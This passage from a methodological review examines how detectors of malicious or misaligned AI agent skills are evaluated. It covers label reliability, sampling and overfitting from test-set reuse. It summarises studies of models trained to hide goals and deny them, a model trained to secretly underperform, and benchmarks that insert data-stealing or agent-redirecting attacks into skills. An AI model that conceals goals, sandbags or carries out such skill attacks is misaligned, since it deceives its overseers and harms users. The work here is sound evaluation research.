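The selection also affects the aligned class. Suspicious and malicious skills make up 40% of the aligned class, so it is a hard test for detectors that react to alarming code. The scanner apparently flagged even the 685 safe, aligned skills by mistake. The set may therefore contain no ordinary, unflagged skills, although they would make up most of a marketplace's uploads. PL-HCL's false-positive rate on ordinary skills is unmeasured.

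The selection also produced the 20% prevalence and the share of malicious skills, which is about 100 times the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed on SkillsMP.

Labelling a random sample of unflagged skills would fill the gap. In an invented example, a scanner flags 5,000 of a marketplace's 100,000 skills, and annotators label 1,000 flagged skills and 1,000 unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
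|---|---:|---:|
| Skills in the marketplace | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Skills labelled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misaligned skills among them | 200 | 10 |
| Misaligned skills the detector catches | 140 | 4 |
| Estimated misaligned skills in the marketplace | 1,000 | 950 |
| Estimated number the detector would catch | 700 | 380 |

Adding up the labelled skills gives a recall of 144/210, or 69%, while weighting each group by its size in the marketplace gives 1,080/1,950, or 55%. The weighted estimate is fairer but much less precise. If the detector had caught one more of the ten unflagged skills, the estimate would be five percentage points higher. For a usable estimate, annotators would have to label several thousand unflagged skills, most of which would be aligned.

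Random sampling is uncommon in language-model benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 17.1% chose at least some items at random, while 46.2% selected items by a rule, as Zhang and colleagues did. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, and argue that a small, well-chosen set can be more informative than a large one.

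### How reliable the labels are

Two annotators independently labelled 144 randomly chosen challenge skills and disagreed on four, so they agreed on 97.2%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most skills are aligned. If both annotators label 20% of skills misaligned, they would agree on $0.2^2+0.8^2=68\%$ even if they assigned the labels at random. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

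$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.972-0.68}{1-0.68}\approx 0.91,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance.

This value is high, but it is based on only four disagreements. The 95% interval for the disagreement rate is about 0.8% to 7.0%, which corresponds to a kappa between 0.98 and 0.78. The sample also contains only about 29 misaligned skills. If all four disagreements were about misaligned skills, the annotators differed on about one in seven of them. Zhang and colleagues do not report which labels the annotators gave.

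The agreement figures that Liu and colleagues report for their review of 762 skills do not fit the full set under the same formula. Agreement of 94.5% and a kappa of 0.89 imply chance agreement of about 50%, which requires roughly half of the skills to be malicious, but only 157 (21%) were. Liu and colleagues also mention nine disagreements, whereas 5.5% of 762 would be 42. The figures would fit a smaller, balanced subset of about 160 skills, so agreement on the full set is uncertain.

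If each of the other 1,300 challenge skills in PL-HCL's set received only one annotator's label, a second annotator would probably disagree on about 36 of them. Suppose that the first annotator was wrong in half of those cases, which makes 18 wrong labels. The effect on PL-HCL's best result depends on where the errors are:

| Where the 18 errors are | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
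| No errors | 69.0% | 0% |
| Skills labelled misaligned that the detector passed | 73.6% | 0% |
| Skills labelled misaligned that the detector flagged | 67.0% | 1.5% |
| Skills labelled aligned, all of which the detector passed | 65.1% | 0% |

Recall changes by at most five percentage points. A false-positive rate of 1.5% instead of zero would matter far more, because it would reduce precision to about 31% at a prevalence of 1%. This is the least likely of the three cases, since the detector would have to repeat 18 of the annotators' mistakes.

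The absence of false alarms is also some evidence about the labels. The detector catches 69% of misaligned skills, so if a few skills labelled aligned were really misaligned, it should flag most of them, and the test would count those flags as false alarms. With just three such skills, the chance of flagging none would be $0.31^3$, or 3%, if the detector's errors were unrelated to the annotators'. Either the aligned class contains almost no misaligned skills, or the detector and the annotators miss the same ones. The second is quite realistic, since subtle mismatches are hard for both to detect, and it would mean that the reported recall is too high.

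Rechecking only the 91 missed skills would bias the result, because every correction would raise the measured recall. The annotators should instead recheck random samples of the detector's hits, misses and correct passes, without knowing which is which.

### Evidence that the detector cannot see

A label can be correct even when nothing in the detector's input justifies it. SkillScreen reads only SKILL.md, and it missed the same 42 of 1,500 malicious skills in all five training runs. Huang and colleagues found no malicious evidence in the text of several of them and suggest that their labels may rest on code in other files in the package. GPT-5.5 read the same text and caught nine of the 42, so perhaps as many as 33 have no malicious evidence in SKILL.md.

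Such labels matter most at high recall. To catch 99% of the malicious skills, SkillScreen can miss at most 15. If more than 15 look harmless in SKILL.md, the threshold must be low enough to flag some of them, which also flags many benign skills. Part of SkillScreen's 22.6% false-positive rate at that recall may therefore come from the labels, and more training on SKILL.md alone would not remove that part.

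PL-HCL can also read scripts, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Of the corpus packages with resource files, 21% exceed the 10,240-token limit used in training. If the final test shortens packages to the same length, the decisive line may be cut. A sandbox run can also reveal what a remote server sends, which the package does not contain. Zhang and colleagues limit the task to evidence in the package, so the annotators had to disregard anything they learned only from the sandbox. The annotators could have recorded whether the decisive evidence was in the metadata, the instructions, a resource file or only the sandbox log. Recall could then be reported for each group.

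A transcript may not show whether an AI model's statement is a lie. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contextual from introspective falsehoods. A contextual falsehood contradicts something established earlier in the conversation, so a reader of the transcript can identify it. An introspective falsehood contradicts what the model believes, so the same sentence can be a lie from one model and honest from another.

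The training dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Their labels do not depend on which model reads the transcripts. Most labels follow from how the researchers built the examples. For instance, they take an answer already known to be false, add the question "Did you answer accurately?" and let the assistant reply "Yes" or "No".

An estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but this estimate comes from checking them against another language model's judgement. Errors at this rate limit what a test can measure. If 0.74% of the transcripts labelled honest actually contained lies, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.74%.

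To label introspective falsehoods, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to establish each model's beliefs separately. In one test, they kept a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten neutral attempts, then added a hint that led it to change its answer. In another, they took eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and compared each model's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of goals it did not have.

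If the same words are equally likely to be true or false, a detector that reads only the transcript has an AUROC of 0.5. Probes that read activations reached 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight models, which is strong evidence that the activations contain information that the text lacks.

The weakest result, an AUROC of 0.63, came from a model trained to secretly underperform at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denials are honest and the labels are wrong. In support, they report that the AUROC rises to 0.93 once the conversation includes an example of the hidden behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but labels revised after a poor score need independent evidence, because otherwise any failure of the detector could be blamed on the labels.

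### Confirming labels by running the skill

Researchers can also label malicious skills based on what happens when an agent runs them. Liu and colleagues started with 98,380 skills from two registries and selected 4,287 candidates using pattern matching and a language model that read the instructions. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in a container with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious. Two reviewers examined those and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both considered malice at least probable, which left 157.

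A skill that sends a planted password to an unknown server is hard to explain as harmless, so the positive labels are probably reliable. The lack of a label is much weaker evidence that a skill is safe. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 93.2% had dormant triggers that the short run had not activated. Another 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. If these rates hold for all unconfirmed candidates, there are about 80 missed attacks and 3,850 dormant triggers. The confirmed share of 0.16% is therefore a minimum, and the share would be about 4% if every dormant trigger belonged to a real attack.

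That review did not cover the 94,093 skills that the first filter passed. Even if a random check of 300 of them found nothing malicious, up to 1% could still be malicious, or about 940 skills, which is six times the number confirmed.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) generates most of its attacks instead of searching for them. It defines 108 combinations of attack route, harmful behaviour and hiding place, and a program inserts an attack of the chosen type into a legitimate skill. A coding agent then loads the result in a sandbox, and the skill enters the benchmark only if the system logs show the intended harm. The program uses failed attempts to improve the next ones. This produced 3,214 malicious skills. The benchmark also has 703 malicious skills from public sources, 27 test samples and 4,000 benign skills.

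Generating attacks gives much wider coverage than collecting them. Two accounts published 81% of the 703 collected skills, and 86.3% used the same trick, a fake prerequisite for the agent to install. Scoring detectors on the collected skills alone moved VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus scanners, from near the bottom of the ranking to the top and changed its recall by 66.3 percentage points. On the full benchmark, the strongest detector designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks written as code but did far worse on attacks written as instructions to the agent.

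PL-HCL's 294 misaligned skills were also all collected rather than generated. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many developers wrote them or which kinds of mismatch they contain, so the set could be similarly narrow.

Generated attacks have their own biases. When Guo and colleagues ran them in the sandbox, 94.5% of the code attacks worked but only 75.8% of the instruction attacks did, probably because an instruction attack works only if the agent follows the instruction. The benchmark therefore leaves out attacks that failed on this agent but might work on another. About 81% of its malicious skills also come from one generator, and a detector could learn to recognise that generator's patterns, as with PL-HCL's artificial mismatches. A sandbox can confirm that a skill steals data, but someone still has to compare that behaviour with the skill's description to decide whether the skill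 is misaligned.

### What publication does to a challenge set

Publishing a challenge set lets other researchers check its labels and test rival detectors on it, but it also lets them train detectors on the set. SkillScreen's training data include part of MalSkillBench, so the benchmark as a whole is no longer a held-out test for SkillScreen. Many benchmarks also reuse existing items. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks take items from earlier benchmarks or human exams, and they warn that this makes the items more likely to be in models' pretraining data.

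Feng and colleagues expect developers to train published failures out of their next models, so they restrict the detector's training data instead of hiding the test. Anyone can read MOOD's seven sets of failures, but a result is valid only if the detector was built solely from a pretrained model and MOOD's own training data. This works well for comparing methods, but it can't evaluate a finished commercial guard model, because outsiders don't know what its developers trained it on.

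Controlled access requires researchers to apply for the data. Liu and colleagues ask applicants for their institution and intended use and forbid them to share the samples, while the labels and analysis scripts are open to everyone. Restricting the samples limits the spread of working malware and makes the samples less likely to end up in a training corpus. But the registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them, so running the published pipeline again would not find the same set. The registries had also grown to 12.6 times their original size by a later count in 2026. Removing the skills was clearly right, but the gated archive is now the main way to check the original result.

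Zhang and colleagues restrict access to 60 of the misaligned skills, so a team without access would test on the other 234. PL-HCL's recall on those 234 could be anywhere from 61% to 87%, depending on how many of the 60 it detected. Publishing its recall on the open skills separately would give such teams a figure to compare with.

Dated refreshes replace the test with items written after the base models' training cutoff, but each edition may be easier or harder than the last. Even between two equally difficult editions with about 294 misaligned skills each, chance can change a detector's recall by up to 7 or 8 percentage points. The organisers should therefore run several older detectors on every new edition, so that a harder test does not make new detectors look worse.

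Organisers can keep some items private and run other people's detectors on them. If they split the items at random, a large gap between public and private scores suggests that a detector has been exposed to the public items. Small gaps are hard to interpret because they can arise by chance. If 100 of the 294 misaligned skills were private, the recall of a detector that catches 69% overall could differ by about 11 percentage points between the two portions by chance alone. Outsiders also can't correct wrong labels they can't see, which is a serious drawback when 18 errors can change the conclusions.

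A delayed release avoids much of the conflict between secrecy and reproducibility. The organisers would keep each edition private for a fixed period, such as a year, then publish its items, labels and annotation notes when the next edition replaces it. Working malware would stay under controlled access. Other researchers could check every result after the delay, and the current test would still contain only items that no developer had been able to download.

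## How repeated use of the test set inflates results

Keeping a challenge set private stops developers from training on it, but they can still use its scores to choose a threshold, a prompt, the labelled examples in that prompt, the layer a probe reads, a checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) or a random seed. Part of the best score is then due to luck and won't carry over to new items.

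### The gain from reporting the best setting

Suppose that $K$ settings have the same true recall $\theta$, and that setting $k$ has a measured recall of $\theta+\sigma z_k$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard error and the $z_k$ are independent and roughly standard normal. The largest $z_k$ is below $x$ only if all of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^K$. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest value, so the best measured recall is on average

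$$\theta+\sigma m_K,\qquad m_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

PL-HCL's recall has a standard error of 0.027. If the settings' errors were independent, the best of three equally good settings would gain about 0.023 and the best of twelve about 0.044. Settings tested on the same skills gain less, because an unusually easy set of skills raises all their scores together. If every pair of settings disagrees on a share $d$ of the $n$ misaligned skills, $\sqrt{d/(2n)}$ replaces $\sigma$.

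| Settings tried | $m_K$ | Gain in recall, independent errors | Gain in recall, same 294 skills, 10% disagreement |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.044 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.068 | 0.033 |

A gain of 0.044 is about 13 skills, slightly more than the 12 that separate PL-HCL's two trained models. A developer who tries twelve versions of a new detector and runs the baseline once could therefore report a gap of that size between two equally good detectors. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many versions the developer tried. Many papers don't even allow for ordinary sampling error; only 16.0% of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

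The gain grows slowly with $K$ if the developer fixes the settings in advance, but it can grow much faster if each new version builds on earlier scores. For example, on a test of 1,000 items, half of them misaligned, the best of 100 sets of random labels will be about 54% accurate. If the developer instead reverses every set that scores below 50% and takes a majority vote on each item, accuracy rises to about 60%, even though the developer has seen only the scores. Real tuning is less extreme, but a detector benefits in the same way from many small changes that were each kept because they raised the test score.

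### What Zhang and colleagues chose on the challenge set

In their summary table, Zhang and colleagues report each model's result with the number of prompt examples (0, 2 or 5) that worked best on the challenge set. This is selection on test data, but they also publish the results for all three numbers, base their main comparisons on those full results, and tune no model's threshold on the challenge set. The table also shows the untrained models at their best settings, so it does not favour the trained ones.

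The resulting inflation is probably small. Foundation-Sec-8B made 133 detections with no examples, 203 with two and 201 with five. The first result is too far below the others to be explained by luck, so the choice was effectively between two and five examples, which performed almost equally well. Choosing the better of two such settings adds 0.007 to 0.015 to recall on average, or two to four skills.

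Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the prompt wording or the weights for different kinds of training pair, so these choices are harder to check. They describe the challenge set as reserved for the final evaluation, which suggests that they made these choices without it. Qwen-3-8B also went through the first contrastive round, where it classified 99.4% of the internal test examples correctly, but the challenge-set results include only its untrained version. A plausible reason is that they skipped testing the trained version to save computing time. But if they tested it and left out the result, the two models they report would be a selected sample.

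### Where the examples in the prompt come from

Zhang and colleagues also do not say where the labelled examples in their prompts came from. The challenge set is the only collection of human-labelled skills they describe, although they mention removing overlaps with "supervision sources", which might have supplied the examples.

If the examples in the prompt came from the challenge set, the researchers should have left them out of the scoring. The number of misaligned skills caught plus the number missed is 294 whether the prompt has zero, two or five examples, so the scoring included every misaligned skill each time. Either the misaligned examples came from elsewhere, or the model could read the correct labels of a few test skills in its prompt. The direct effect of such a leak would be small, because five skills are 1.7% of 294.

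Choosing the examples by their test score could matter more. Foundation-Sec-8B's answers depend heavily on the prompt, so they might differ between sets of examples on far more than 10% of the skills. In that case, picking the best of several sets would inflate recall by more than the amount in the right-hand column of the table. There is no evidence that Zhang and colleagues did this, but stating where the examples came from and how many sets were tried would remove the doubt.

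Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing the eight examples for GPT-5.5 from the training portion of each split and fixing every prompt before sending any test requests. On the main split, the examples raised recall at the default threshold from 72.1% to 87.9% and the false-positive rate from 0.7% to 2.5%. They used only one set of examples per split, so the results don't show how much a different set would change these figures.

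### How large the effect is in practice

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) is the largest study to measure selection on test data, covering 2,047 tabular datasets with two classes. For each dataset, Roth compared a sound procedure with one that contained a single fault, using the same data and folds. The table gives the average rise in AUROC.

| What the test score decided | Rise in AUROC |
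|---|---:|
| Which of ten random seeds to report | 0.045 |
| Which of ten model configurations to use | 0.040 |
| Which algorithm to use | 0.013 |
| When to stop training | 0.008 |

Choosing among ten configurations raised the score on 92% of the datasets. By contrast, fitting preprocessing steps such as scaling on the whole dataset changed AUROC by less than 0.005 in almost every condition, although textbooks warn against it.

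A separate experiment on seeds agrees closely with the formula for $m_K$. For random forests, choosing the best of 10 seeds gained 0.016 and the best of 100 gained 0.026. The ratio of these gains is 1.63, which matches the predicted $m_{100}/m_{10}$ of 2.51/1.54. Choosing the best seed gained nothing for logistic regression, because the seed does not affect its results. The random forest gain for 10 seeds is much smaller than the 0.045 in the table, so the size of the effect depends on the set-up.

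Some of the gain from choosing a configuration is real, because some configurations are better than others. Roth measured this gain by comparing the chosen configuration with a random one. To estimate how much of the gain is luck, Roth assumed that different seeds of one algorithm are equally good, so any gain from choosing a seed is luck. On this assumption, luck makes up about 90% of the gain from choosing a configuration when a dataset has 2,000 rows, but only 10% when it has 10,000.

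| Rows | Best of ten configurations | Best of ten seeds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.115 | 0.137 |
| 200 | 0.068 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 |

The gain from choosing the best seed falls sharply, from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, but the first four rows of the table come from 239 datasets and the last two from 152 larger ones. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which would reduce the gain only to about 0.037. The change of datasets probably explains much of the remaining fall, so it is doubtful that choosing the best seed becomes harmless at 5,000 rows. The study covers only tabular data and mostly simple classifiers, so its figures are a rough guide to detectors built on language models.

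Choosing a metric after seeing the results is another form of selection. Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets using six common metrics, and the choice of metric changed the winner on 31% of the datasets. Since PL-HCL's metrics give conflicting results, a developer of a similar detector could easily find one that favours their detector.

Natarajan and colleagues, for example, compared a standard deception probe with others built from different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. The standard probe's average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689. Using held-out validation samples to choose one probe for all ten datasets raised the average to 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing its results raised it to 0.797, a gain of 0.108. They call 0.797 a post-hoc ceiling, which is fair because nobody could have made those choices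 before seeing the results.

Some of the difference between 0.032 and 0.108 is real, because different probes suit different kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues checked this by choosing the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset and ranking all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance, but the stability varied widely between datasets. On a dataset of lies told under pressure, where the best probe gained 0.323, the same probe came first in nine of ten random splits. On another, where models repeat an earlier lie, the best probe gained 0.162, but the rankings on the two halves correlated at only 0.20. That dataset has about 200 replies, which gives AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the best of 16 equally good probes could gain up to 0.07 by luck.

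Choosing a threshold using test scores has a different effect. The next table compares false-positive rates at two thresholds, one chosen to give exactly 99% recall on the test set and one that Huang and colleagues fixed beforehand on validation data. ModernBERT-large is a text classifier they trained as a baseline.

| Detector and split | False positives, threshold from test scores | False positives, threshold fixed on validation data | Test recall at the fixed threshold |
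|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SkillScreen, families kept together | 22.6% | 21.4% | 98.9% |
| ModernBERT-large, families kept together | 30.4% | 30.2% | 98.9% |
| Word-frequency classifier, families kept together | 45.6% | 60.6% | 99.3% |
| SkillScreen, random split | 6.6% | 6.8% | 99.0% |
| Word-frequency classifier, random split | 28.1% | 41.0% | 99.4% |

The word-frequency classifier's false-positive rate on the family split rises by 15 percentage points when the threshold is chosen from validation data instead of test scores. Part of this rise is linked to higher recall, since the validation threshold catches about five more of the 1,500 malicious skills, but it also flags 67 more of the 447 benign ones. The other two detectors show almost no change, so choosing a threshold from test scores does not always inflate a detector's results.

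Reading the threshold from the test set makes the detector appear to hit its recall target exactly. This hides a risk, because nobody knows in advance which threshold will give 99% recall on new skills, and in use the detector's recall will be somewhat above or below the target. The word-frequency classifier's published interval of 30.0% to 66.2% includes both of its rates on the family split. Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 on the test set is worse, because it selects the cut-off that happens to suit those particular items.

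### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to make every choice on a separate validation set, which for PL-HCL should contain naturally occurring mismatches. Llama-3.1-8B did much better than Foundation-Sec-8B on artificially altered descriptions but caught fewer of the natural mismatches, so artificial validation pairs could favour the wrong model.

At the challenge set's rate of misalignment, finding 100 natural cases means labelling about 490 skills. Taking 94 of the existing 294 misaligned skills for validation would leave 200 for the test and raise the standard error of recall from 0.027 to 0.033. A validation set of 94 is also too small to compare settings reliably. If two settings disagree on 10% of misaligned skills and one has a true recall 2 points higher, validation would identify the better one only about 73% of the time. But choosing the worse setting this way would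 make the detector only slightly worse and would not inflate the test score.

Small datasets may not have enough items both to choose a probe and to test it. Natarajan and colleagues held out 50 samples from each of three datasets to choose their single probe. They list AI Liar, one of the three, as having 54 samples. If that is the total before the split, only four remained for the test.

Freezing all settings before the test prevents selection only if the researchers also decide beforehand how to handle failed runs. Huang and colleagues did this in their experiments with fewer training labels. Five runs were unusable because they had tied validation scores at the threshold, so the researchers replaced each with the next unused seed, following a rule they had set in advance. When they retrained ModernBERT-large on faster hardware, they committed to reporting the new runs before seeing the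 results. They also report averages over seeds. SkillScreen's false-positive rate at the default threshold ranged from 1.8% to 5.2% over five seeds, with a mean of 3.3%, so reporting only the best seed would have made the rate look almost half as high.

The drawback of freezing a choice is that a bad guess still affects the reported result. If Zhang and colleagues had committed to a prompt without examples, they would have reported 133 detections instead of 203.

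Nested validation allows every item to serve in the test without helping to choose the setting that classifies it:

1. Divide the challenge set into five parts, with each structural family in one part.
2. Set one part aside and choose the best setting on the other four.
3. Use that setting to label the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each part, then combine the labels and calculate recall.

This usually means training a model many times. It would take little compute for PL-HCL, because none of the training uses the challenge set. The researchers could run each trained version on all 1,444 skills once, store the scores and do the rest in seconds. The result measures the whole procedure, including the choice of setting, which may differ from part to part. It is no longer a fair estimate if the researchers look at it, change the list of candidate settings and run the procedure again.

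The five results from detectors retrained on every part are also not independent. When Roth calculated 95% confidence intervals from five-fold results in the usual way, the intervals contained the score on a large held-out set only 55% of the time.

A benchmark's organisers can also limit what developers learn from each test. The crudest method is a cap on submissions, which reduces $K$ but makes it hard to find bugs. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so that small lucky changes don't encourage the developer. Another version replaces the preset margin with the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If the two differ on 10% of PL-HCL's misaligned skills, the new one would have to catch at least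 six more to receive a new score, so the leaderboard would miss real improvements of one or two skills.

The Ladder's theoretical guarantee is too weak to help here. It bounds the error of the published best score by a constant times $(\log(Kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which is about 0.30 for 12 submissions and 294 items before multiplying by the constant. The rule may work far better in practice than this bound guarantees.

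*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that reports scores while revealing little about the test set. When a developer asks for a score, the program compares the score on the training data with the score on the test data. If the two are within a margin of each other, it returns the training score, which the developer already knew. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added and counts the request against a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the test set needs replacing.

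This method suits PL-HCL poorly as it stands. The training mismatches are artificial and the test mismatches are natural, so the two scores would differ even without overfitting, and almost every question would use up some of the budget. The organisers would need a second set of natural cases to compare with. The noise also makes recall estimates less precise when there are few positives, because it has to be large enough to hide the effect of any single item. With 294 positives, each one already moves recall by about a third of a percentage point.

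### Why many benchmarks seem to survive reuse

There is good evidence that repeated testing often does less damage than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, where participants submit predictions many times. During a competition, a public ranking shows their scores on one part of the test data. A separate, private part is used only once, to decide the final ranking. If participants had adapted to the public part, their scores should have been lower on the private part, but most competitions showed little sign of this.

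Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on a new test set that Recht and colleagues built in 2019 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Roth attributes the drop to years of reuse of the old test set, but Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, because models that did better on the old test set generally did better on the new one too.

The formula for the gain helps explain these results. Competing models often make the same mistakes, which reduces the disagreement $d$, and large test sets have small standard errors. With 10,000 items and a score of 0.69, the best of 100 independent settings gains only about 0.012, compared with 0.068 for 294 items.

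Recall on PL-HCL's challenge set is measured on only those 294 items. Recall on the malicious, misaligned skills would depend on 60 items, and the best of 12 independent settings could then gain almost 0.10 by chance. Kaggle participants also can't see the labels of the private part of the test set, whereas most of PL-HCL's challenge set is public, with labels, and has no private counterpart.

Zhang and colleagues report only three settings per model, so repeated testing is unlikely to have inflated their results much. The risk is greater for later detectors, whose developers can study the published errors, adjust their methods and test again as often as they like. If ten teams each try ten versions and only the best is published, a gain of three to seven points in recall over PL-HCL could be due to luck alone.
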